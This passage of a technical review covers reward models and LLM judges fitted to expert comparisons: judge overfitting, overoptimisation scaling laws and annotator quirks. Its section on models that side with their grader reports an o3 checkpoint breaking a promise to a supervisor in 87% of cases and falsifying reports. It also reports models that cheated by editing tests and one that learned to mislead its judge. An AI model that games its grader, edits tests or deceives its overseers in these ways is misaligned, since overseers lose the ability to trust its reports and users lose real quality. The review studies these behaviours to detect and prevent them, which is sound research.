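The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers as they trained on more data. Averaged over five benchmarks, the share of pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 73% to 82% for the smaller judge and from 78% to 83% for the larger one. This is evidence that more fine-tuning does not always make a judge more dependent on superficial cues. However, GPT-4.1 reached 86% without any judge training, and a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong.

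Other fine-tuned judges vary in how much more consistent they are than their base models. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one judge was 54% less inconsistent than its base model, while another was only 3% less inconsistent. *JudgePanel* (2026) still finds order bias in most specialised judges.

Resistance to misleading style seems to have come mainly from better base models. On RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator can spot subtle errors despite differences in style, the larger FARE judge scored 90.5%. Its base model, gpt-oss-20B, scored 89.9% before fine-tuning.

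### How long a fine-tuned judge lasts

A fine-tuned judge is trained on answers from today's language models but will soon have to evaluate answers from newer ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges evaluate answers from newer models, answers from older models, and answers to questions that were not in their training data.

The researchers used competition maths problems with known answers. Older, weaker models solved 17% to 26% of these problems, and newer, stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. The researchers trained the judge on 70,000 pairs and tested it on 2,500. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing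 would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues compared three ways of training judges on explanations and verdicts written by GPT-4o. The first, imitation, trains the judge to reproduce explanations that reach the right verdict. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to prefer those explanations to ones that reach the wrong verdict. The third combines the two.

The table shows differences in accuracy, in percentage points:

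- **Newer answers** compares a judge's accuracy on newer models' answers with its accuracy on older models' answers, after training on older ones.
- **Retrained, newer** and **retrained, older** show what changes when the judge trains from scratch on newer answers instead of older ones.
- **New questions** compares unseen questions with questions from the training set that have fresh answers. Here the judge trained and was tested on newer models' answers.

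| Base model | Training | Newer answers | Retrained, newer | Retrained, older | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | −3.0 | – | – | −0.7 |
| | Imitation | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −4.2 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | None | −4.7 | – | – | +0.4 |
| | Imitation | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | +0.6 |
| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −5.5 |
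| | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | None | −2.7 | – | – | +0.3 |
| | Imitation | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −2.4 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −9.4 |
| | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −10.2 |

Every fine-tuned judge did worse on newer models' answers, with an average loss of 3.6 points. The same judge models without fine-tuning lost an average of 3.5 points, so most of the drop probably reflects harder pairs. Singh and colleagues, however, conclude that fine-tuned judges are not future-proof.

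Retraining gives better evidence that judges go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same pairs. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on newer answers by 4.1 points on average and lowered it on older ones by only 1.1 points. Retraining is therefore worthwhile, but a judge trained on older answers is still far better than one with no fine-tuning. With both methods combined, Mistral-24B trained on older answers scored 65% on newer ones, compared with 38% before fine-tuning.

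The last column shows the clearest sign of overfitting. Without fine-tuning, the judges did about equally well on the training questions and the new ones, so the two sets were similarly difficult. After fine-tuning, eight of the nine judges did worse on the new questions, and the largest model scored up to 10 points lower on them. The judges may have memorised the correct answers to the training questions, which would help them judge fresh attempts at the same problems. When experts choose between two essays, there is no single correct answer to memorise, so judges trained on those preferences could lose less.

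The same pattern appeared on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, but the effects were smaller. Retraining raised scores on newer answers by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and scores were 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on new questions.

Singh and colleagues also took a DPO judge trained on older answers and continued its training on newer ones. This took about a third as many training steps as retraining from scratch, but improved accuracy less. On new maths questions with newer answers, continued training raised accuracy by 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral and 0 for Ministral, while retraining from scratch raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3.

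An expert-labeled test set should therefore contain new tasks as well as new answers to old tasks. It also makes sense to collect some fresh expert comparisons whenever a new generation of models comes out, to test the judge and, if necessary, retrain it.

### Favouring a particular model's answers

A reward model can also consistently overrate one language model's answers. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score many language models' answers to 805 questions. The scores broadly followed the language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, but Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model trained on preference data, sometimes scored higher than much stronger models.

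Their correction uses public votes to work out how often the favoured model should win. Chatbot Arena gives each model an Elo rating, and the expected win rate of the favoured model against a reference model is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_reference − Elo_favoured) / 400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. If the favoured model is 50 points behind, it should win about 43% of the time. The method then has four steps:

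1. Both models answer the same 20,000 prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The researchers find the constant that, when added to all the favoured model's scores, makes its average predicted win rate equal P.
3. They label each pair again with the adjusted scores. If the constant is −2, the favoured model loses every pair in which it led by less than 2.
4. They fine-tune the reward model on the new labels for one pass.

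With GPT-4o-mini as the reference, the correction raised the chat score of the Skywork reward model on RM-Bench from 68.7 to 73.9. Training on the same pairs without the correction gave 68.9, so the gain did not come from the extra data. Three other reward models gained 2.0 to 2.6 points. The fifth started with much less bias and gained only 0.2. The corrected Skywork model's win rates for two language models not used in the correction also moved closer to the public's.

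The method is crude, however, because it lowers the scores of the favoured model's good and bad answers by the same amount. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones in the original labels, but only 0.6 times as often after the correction, so the reward model learned to penalise them. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, three of the five reward models did slightly worse after the correction. Fitting a separate constant for each type of prompt raised Skywork's average score by another 0.9 points.

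Public votes also reflect public taste. A developer could use experts' win rates instead, which would take far fewer judgements than labelling every pair. For example, with 200 expert comparisons between two models, the developer could estimate the win rate to within about 7 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning or prompting a stronger model

A developer can avoid this kind of overfitting by prompting a stronger general model instead of fine-tuning a smaller one. The table compares the two options using the FARE results on three sets of tasks: JudgeBench's difficult pairs; When2Call, which tests whether a judge knows when an AI system should use a tool; and ProcessBench, where the judge must find the first faulty step in a maths solution.

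| Judge | JudgeBench | When2Call | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 59.4 | 61.3 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 70.3 | 70.0 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9 | 75.8 | 84.6 |

After fine-tuning, a small model matched GPT-5 on two specific skills but still scored 21 points lower on JudgeBench. The training set included preference pairs from When2Call's creators, which makes the large gain on that benchmark less surprising.

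Fine-tuning makes most sense when the task is narrow and stable and the developer has thousands of labels. Xu and colleagues trained the larger FARE judge on just 15,000 more pairs about code, which raised its accuracy at comparing software tests by another 10 points, above that of gpt-oss-120B. A small judge is also cheaper and faster, which matters when scoring millions of outputs, and the developer can keep the model and the data in-house. Fine-tuning may be the only good option when experts can recognise quality but can't explain it, as with the flat-band crystals.

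Prompting is a better choice than fine-tuning when there are few labels, when the tasks or criteria keep changing, or when judging requires reasoning that a small model can't do. A 2026 study, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, found most specialised judges too limited for general use, and *JudgePanel* found that even specialised judges with 70 billion parameters did not consistently beat general models.

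Most of this evidence comes from questions with objectively correct answers that a stronger model can solve by itself. That ability gives it no advantage in predicting a panel's preferences. In Li and colleagues' experiment with simulated preferences, fine-tuning raised a judge's agreement with the majority from 81% to 87%. A developer with enough labels should therefore test both a stronger model and a fine-tuned judge on the same held-out expert judgements.

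Huang and colleagues used a fine-tuned judge for most cases and sent those where it had low confidence to GPT-4. This matched GPT-4's accuracy at half the cost. The method works only if the fine-tuned judge has low confidence when it is wrong, so it would fail if the judge followed a misleading cue with high confidence.

### Precautions and the evidence for them

Developers usually train reward models for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same pairs a second time. The one-pass limit may not apply to judges that write explanations. Singh and colleagues trained theirs for three passes on maths and ten on MMLU-Pro and still got large gains, though they did not test whether fewer passes would have reduced the losses on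 new questions.

Early stopping is a more flexible version of the same precaution. The developer tests the evaluator at intervals on comparisons outside the training set and keeps the version that does best. Held-out loss is the better measure if the evaluator's probabilities matter, and accuracy is better if only its choices matter. Neither measure can detect reliance on a spurious cue that the held-out comparisons share with the training set. The judges that relied on where the reasoning stopped scored nearly perfectly on held-out tasks, so early stopping would have kept them.

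To stop a judge from favouring one position, developers can train it on both orders of each pair, or run it once in each order and average the probabilities. Averaging removes the effect of order on the final verdict but doubles the computation. FARE still gave different verdicts on about 17% of pairs when the order changed, so running both orders is worthwhile even after extensive training. Reward models that score each output separately aren't affected by order.

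Swapping two answers does not change which is longer, so length needs a different approach. Developers can pair answers of similar length, or balance the data so that the preferred answer is the longer one half the time. Either should make length useless for predicting the training labels. Removing one cue still leaves others. In the Community dataset, every answer to a prompt came from the same model, but the reward models still relied on length and on traits of the users.

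Developers sometimes combine several evaluators in an ensemble. *Command A* describes using an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality examples before training on 350,000 better ones. Like averaging judges' scores, this doesn't remove errors that the members share. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two base models twice each, and all four judges came to depend on where the agent's reasoning stopped. Averaging their verdicts would have hidden the problem, because the verdicts agreed almost perfectly until that stopping point changed.

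## Experiments on optimising against a fitted evaluator

An evaluator that does well on held-out comparisons can still fail once developers optimise a system against it, either by picking the highest-scoring of many outputs or by training the system to score highly. A held-out test measures how often the evaluator errs on ordinary outputs, but optimisation favours outputs with extreme scores, which may be excellent or may be overrated by the evaluator. Stronger optimisation makes an overrated output more likely. Overoptimisation begins when the score keeps rising but true quality levels off or falls. This can happen even if the evaluator has not overfitted its training comparisons.

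### A best-of-N example

In best-of-N selection, the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of N outputs for a task. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's score is the true quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. This evaluator picks the better of two random outputs 75% of the time.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that in such a case the fraction of a high score that reflects true quality equals, on average, true quality's share of the variance in scores, which is one half here. When the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of 16 outputs, that output's score averages 2.50 and its true quality averages 1.25. An evaluator without errors would pick an output with an average quality of 1.77.

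Random errors of this kind make the search less effective, but they don't make true quality fall. True quality falls only if the evaluator rewards something bad. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a higher score than any ordinary output, although its true quality is −2.

| N | Winner's score, random errors only | True quality, random errors only | True quality, with the rare flaw |
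|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The flaw appears in 0.2% of random pairs and lowers held-out accuracy from 75.0% to 74.9%, a drop no realistic test would detect. But a search through 1,000 outputs will include at least one flawed output 63% of the time, and whenever it does, it selects a flawed one.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Its examples of bias include a preference for answers that contain claims that they are correct.

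### Distance from the original system

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system and the original. This is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which each output's probability has changed. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and about 2.3 (log 10) if every output the optimised system produces has become ten times as likely.

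For best-of-N selection, the usual formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

If the original system's outputs are ranked by score on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), taking the best of N multiplies the probability of an output at position u by N × u^(N−1). The distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, which is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 0.2 for N = 2, 1.8 for N = 16, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

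Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper limit on the distance, not its exact value. If a system can only answer yes or no, each with probability one half, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N outputs are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts.

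The distance is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a system's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Gao and colleagues found that it moved the system much further from the original than best-of-N selection did for the same improvement. Some changes to a system also increase the distance without affecting quality.

### The rise and fall of true quality

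Tracking how true quality changes during optimisation would take very many human labels. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and tracked how the large reward model's scores changed.

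True quality first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain over the original system:

- best-of-N selection: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-N selection, the gain at first grows in proportion to d, so quadrupling the KL divergence roughly doubles the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

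Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Penalising the system for moving away from the original did not help in their experiments, because it had the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier.

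The effect of the amount of data was less clear. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the results, but going over the same data four times did not. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher peaks and less overoptimisation, but α and β followed no clean trend. A developer therefore couldn't use the results to work out how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons.

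Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits methods such as direct preference optimisation.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing link between data and optimisation. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

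σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

- M is the number of comparisons.
- K is the greatest KL divergence from the original system that the developer allows.
- σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the possible outputs.
- p is the share of all possible outputs that are suitable answers to a given task. It reflects how much comparisons on one task reveal about another.

The proof combines two separate limits. It assumes that true quality is normally distributed and independent across outputs, and that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing the outputs' true quality.

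The limit from K rests on a general inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the output,

average of f in the optimised system ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) in the original system).

Let f be t times the amount by which an output's true quality exceeds the mean. The original system chooses without regard to quality, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

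M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs. The comparisons provide no information about any other output, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared outputs are suitable for a given task. Even a developer who knew the exact quality of each could only pick the best one, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

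No method can beat these limits, but Aouad and colleagues show that a developer can come close. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) outputs uses all M comparisons and ranks those outputs completely. For large M and K, picking the best suitable one gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, though reaching that gain may take more comparisons.

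Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons help much less under this law than under the bounds for learning the reward itself, where four times as many comparisons halve the error. A more accurate evaluator finds the best output more reliably, but the best output in a larger pool is only slightly better than the best in a smaller one.

### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the source of truth. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, had a language model with 4 billion weights write 600 answers to each, and split each prompt's answers into 300 separate pairs. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, making one pass through the data.

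The test used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each reward model, the researchers tried many values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true quality. They also tried a second form of optimisation, which weights each answer in proportion to exp(β × score) and so imitates reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance. In some runs they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

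They fitted a straight line to the peak gain against each of four functions of M. The table shows the share of the variation in peak gain that each line explained.

| Reward model | Labels | Optimisation | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
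| 4B | Exact | Weighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M, which fits nearly as well or, for the smallest reward model with noisy labels, slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 over the whole range, and a square root is almost a straight line over that interval. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger reward models with exact labels, but not for the smallest one.

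The choice between log M and √(log M) makes little practical difference. If log M is right, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would bring as much improvement as going from 3,000 to 300,000 did. If √(log M) is right, the same increase would bring 83% as much.

By the leading term alone, a hundred times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 3,000, raises the ceiling on the gain by

√(log 300,000 / log 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.25,

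or about 25%. The real figure depends on p. If only 1% of outputs are suitable for any given task, the same calculation with pM in place of M gives about 53%. Either way, the returns diminish steeply, and a developer who already has a few thousand good expert comparisons should expect only a moderate benefit from buying many more of the same kind.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied tasks, which complicates the conclusion above. An expert panel would normally spread its first 600 comparisons over far more than two tasks, and might get more out of them.

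The most important limitation is that all the labels came from the 70B model rather than from people. The model applies a single standard, whereas experts disagree and can miss errors that an optimised system learns to produce. The researchers also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a system. However, the law held even though one of its assumptions failed. True quality was somewhat skewed on all four prompts whose distributions the researchers examined.

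### Choosing how far to optimise

The law suggests letting K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K misses some of the possible gain, and with a larger one the system starts to exploit the evaluator's errors. At N = 16, for example, the distance is 1.8 and the gain can't exceed about 1.9 standard deviations, however many comparisons the developer collects, though more comparisons could still bring the gain closer to that limit.

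Since nobody knows p in advance, the rule is more useful for adjusting K than for setting it. A hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising K by log 100, or 4.6, which in best-of-N selection means multiplying N by 100. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast, so a cautious developer would multiply N by only 10. They fitted the height of the peak but not the distance at which it occurs, so the rule rests mostly on theory. It makes sense to start from the rule and then have experts compare outputs at several values of K.

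Fresh comparisons can also be used to train a new version of the evaluator. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same total distance d in k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final quality by βd log k. They assume, but did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round.

### What held-out accuracy predicts

Held-out accuracy predicts the results of light optimisation better than those of heavy optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model does at best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the reward model and the system being trained came from the same model family. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system trained on it.

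A likely reason is that the evaluator scores different outputs in training than in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain other models' answers, while in training the reward model scores only what the current system produces. Best-of-N selection with a modest N stays close to the original system's outputs, but long training can move far away from them.

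Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest demonstration in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned judges on scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, used each judge to train language models, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting models. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

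| Judge used for training | Agreement on held-out answers | Trained model's final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 0.893 | High |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement produced a model with a low score, while training against a judge with slightly lower agreement produced one with a high score. Every trained model eventually got nearly the maximum score from the judge used to train it. Using a larger judge without reasoning only delayed the fall, and a penalty on distance did not prevent it.

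Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the best-scoring model's outputs and found that the model had learned to score highly by misleading gpt-oss-120b instead of answering well. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative-writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to a much stronger model's outputs about 90% of the time.

A common safeguard against overoptimisation is to score outputs with a second judge as well as the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using a stronger judge from another model family, and looks for the point where the scores diverge. A fixed bias in either judge can't explain one judge's scores rising while the other's fall, so this kind of divergence is good evidence of overoptimisation. But if the judges share a weakness, both sets of scores can rise while quality falls, so experts also need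 to judge some of the optimised outputs.

### Models that side with their grader

In best-of-N selection, the system has no information that an evaluator exists. A capable model in training can infer that it is being graded and act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to observe because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one trying to serve its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

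The researchers tested whether a model follows the grader or its users by changing the model's beliefs about what each prefers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, that described the grader as rewarding one style of code and users as preferring another. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style far more often than the second copy does, the model is following the grader. Putting the information in a prompt would be less reliable, because the model might recognise a test. Stating only the grader's preference would be ambiguous, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

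Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader instead of users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional law as training progressed. Its behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The next experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite.

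| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read the documents, so the documents did not create its dishonesty. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

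To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The evidence on o3 still comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and it depends on the assumption that the documents changed only the intended beliefs.

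The finding makes systematic errors in an evaluator fitted to expert comparisons more serious. If the evaluator scores answers that look finished higher than answers that admit a problem, a reward-seeking model can search for this weakness instead of finding it only by chance. The experts' comparisons should therefore include pairs in which the more impressive output breaks a rule or hides a failure, so that the evaluator learns to score the honest output higher.

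Developers also need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the training evaluator. A reward-seeking model may do well on any test where it can guess what the grader rewards, so a good score doesn't show that it shares the experts' standard. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends auditing models for this tendency during training rather than after release. It adds that even a perfect grader would not be enough, because the model could still behave differently when it believes it isn't being graded.

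## Studies of expert panels and annotator quirks

Fitting one evaluator to a panel's comparisons makes the most sense if the experts share a standard. If each expert follows only their own habits, the evaluator learns a blend of those habits that depends on who is on the panel. An annotator quirk is a stable habit, of one annotator or a whole panel, that is not part of the standard the evaluator is meant to learn.

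Experts have quirks. In 2012, *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* fitted a separate model to each chemist's choices among molecular fragments. Size mattered most to one chemist, who favoured larger fragments, while polarity mattered most to another. In the study of Chinese paintings, Zhao and colleagues found that some specialists never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. The share of comparisons in which a specialist chose option A ranged from 52.8% to 70.0%. Specialists in different genres judged different paintings, which could explain part of this variation.

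### A test for a shared standard

Okabe and colleagues looked for a shared standard among the ten researchers who judged the same 200 pairs of band diagrams, using their own hand-written flatness score as a reference. The score is the width of the narrowest band among those that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level (roughly, the highest energy that electrons fill) over at least half of the plotted path. If the experts departed from this score only through random errors, the score could replace them.

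Suppose one expert goes against the score at rate e₁ and another at rate e₂, independently. With only two options, the experts disagree with each other exactly when one follows the score and the other does not. The chance of that is

e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁).

In the separate training set of 3,504 votes, 21% went against the score. If two experts each went against the score at that rate, independently of each other, they would disagree 2 × 0.21 × 0.79 = 33% of the time. If real experts disagree less often than this, they tend to reject the score on the same comparisons.

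Okabe and colleagues used ten experts' votes on the shared set to calculate how much each pair would disagree if their errors were independent. Of the 45 pairs, 44 disagreed less than predicted.

### Allowing for difficulty

Experts with no common standard can produce the same result if some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, and every expert agrees with the score on those. On the other half, each expert independently disagrees with the score 42% of the time. Each expert's overall rate is still 21%, so the predicted disagreement between experts is still 33%. But the experts never disagree with each other on the easy half and disagree 49% of the time on the hard half, so their overall disagreement is 24%, 9 points below the prediction.

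Okabe and colleagues therefore grouped the comparisons by how far apart the two materials' scores were and predicted the experts' disagreement within each group. With ten groups, the experts still disagreed 7.5 percentage points less often than predicted. This means that two experts both rejected the score on about 4 more comparisons in 100 than they would have if their errors were independent.

The difference in scores only partly measures difficulty, so the researchers also simulated a panel with no shared standard. For each comparison, they kept the observed share of votes for the better-scoring material but raised any share below 50% to 50%. They reasoned that difficulty can reduce experts to guessing but cannot make most of them choose the wrong side. In 400 simulations, the gap between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 3.6 points and never reached 7.5.

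The count of 44 of 45 is more striking but is weaker evidence, because it appeared in 4% to 9% of the simulations. The best illustration of a shared standard is a set of six comparisons on which at least eight experts chose a side and at least 80% of those experts rejected the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

### Shared standard or shared bias

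The test detects anything that makes experts disagree with the score in the same way, including a shared bias. A misleading diagram can lead most of a panel to the wrong answer, but the simulation assumes this doesn't happen. The experts in this study saw bands up to 0.4 electronvolts from the Fermi level, twice the range the score covers. A flat band at 0.3 electronvolts could therefore influence all ten experts without affecting the score. Their agreement doesn't establish whether they used good physical judgement or were influenced by how the researchers drew the diagrams.

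Okabe and colleagues also gave the 200 comparisons to GPT-5.4, a model that can read images. In 25 of the 27 cases where the expert majority and the score disagreed, the model chose the same material as the majority. Removing the chemical composition from the images made little difference. The experts' criterion therefore seems to be visible in the diagrams, and recognising it may not take years of research. The model's agreement with the experts doesn't show that the criterion is correct, since a model trained on human work could have the same bias.

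Physical measurements are more useful for settling this. The fitted reward model ranked KCo₂As₂ highly, although the score excludes it because no band is flat over enough of the path. Earlier researchers had attributed this compound's unusual magnetic behaviour to a flat band, so the experts' standard may capture something real that the score misses. But this is a hand-picked example. A stronger test would measure the properties of a random sample of materials on which the reward model and the score disagree.

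### Estimating the flip rate

Another possible explanation for the 21% is that experts sometimes record the wrong choice. Okabe and colleagues estimated this flip rate mainly from comparisons where the reward model gives one material a high chance of being chosen. If that chance is 99% and experts still choose the other material 5% of the time, slips are a natural explanation. Comparisons where the model gives each material a 50% chance provide no information about mistakes, because a reversed vote is as likely as a correct one.

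The flip rate has to be estimated on held-out votes, because the reward model fits even the mistakes in its training votes. The researchers therefore used cross-fitting, estimating the rate on the fifth of the comparisons left out of each fit. In a side test with a cruder method, the estimate was 6.8% on training votes and 30.4% on unseen ones. The cruder method overstates the rate, but the difference shows how much memorisation can lower an estimate made on training votes.

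The final estimate was 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. To check the method, the researchers reversed a known share of the labels in a set of 2,714 comparisons labelled by the flatness score.

| Labels reversed | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 27.8% |

The method works reasonably well at low rates, which is where the experts' estimate lies.

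The 5% flip rate covers only slips that are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons. It leaves out indecision on close calls, which the Bradley–Terry curve already accounts for, so it does not establish that the other 16 points of disagreement come from a shared standard. The votes on the shared set are better evidence of a shared standard, because they show directly that experts disagree with the score on the same comparisons.

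### What the fitted reward achieved

The researchers then used the reward model to steer a crystal generator. A blinded rater preferred the steered generator's crystals to the original's in 65% of 231 decisive comparisons (95% interval 59% to 71%). Another 98 comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win lowers the figure to 60.5%. The steered crystals had the better flatness score in 57% of comparisons.

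Blinding prevented deliberate favouritism, but the rater was one of the authors, so the result reflects the taste of one person who knew the project well. A vote by several experts from outside the team would be more convincing.

The 65% came from a reward model fitted to only the 1,172 votes that had passed quality control. A model fitted to all 3,504 votes had a win rate of 55%, with an interval of 48% to 61%, which includes the 50% that would mean no improvement. The researchers ran the two evaluations separately, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that checking votes can matter more than tripling their number.

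### The medicinal chemists

An earlier study in drug discovery had a larger panel and less agreement. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected more than 5,000 choices from 35 chemists at Novartis. For each choice, a chemist saw two molecules and picked the one they would rather pursue in an early search for drug candidates. The researchers kept the question vague to capture intuition.

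The study first measured agreement in two pilot rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists. Everyone in a round judged the same 200 pairs and saw 20 pairs again to test consistency. Agreement between chemists, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. The chemists agreed more with their own earlier choices, with a kappa of about 0.6 in both rounds.

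These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement was inconsistency. Assume that each chemist has a settled preference on every pair but reverses it at random at a constant rate, and that both options are equally popular. If two chemists' settled preferences match on a share s of pairs, then

kappa between chemists = (2s − 1) × kappa with oneself.

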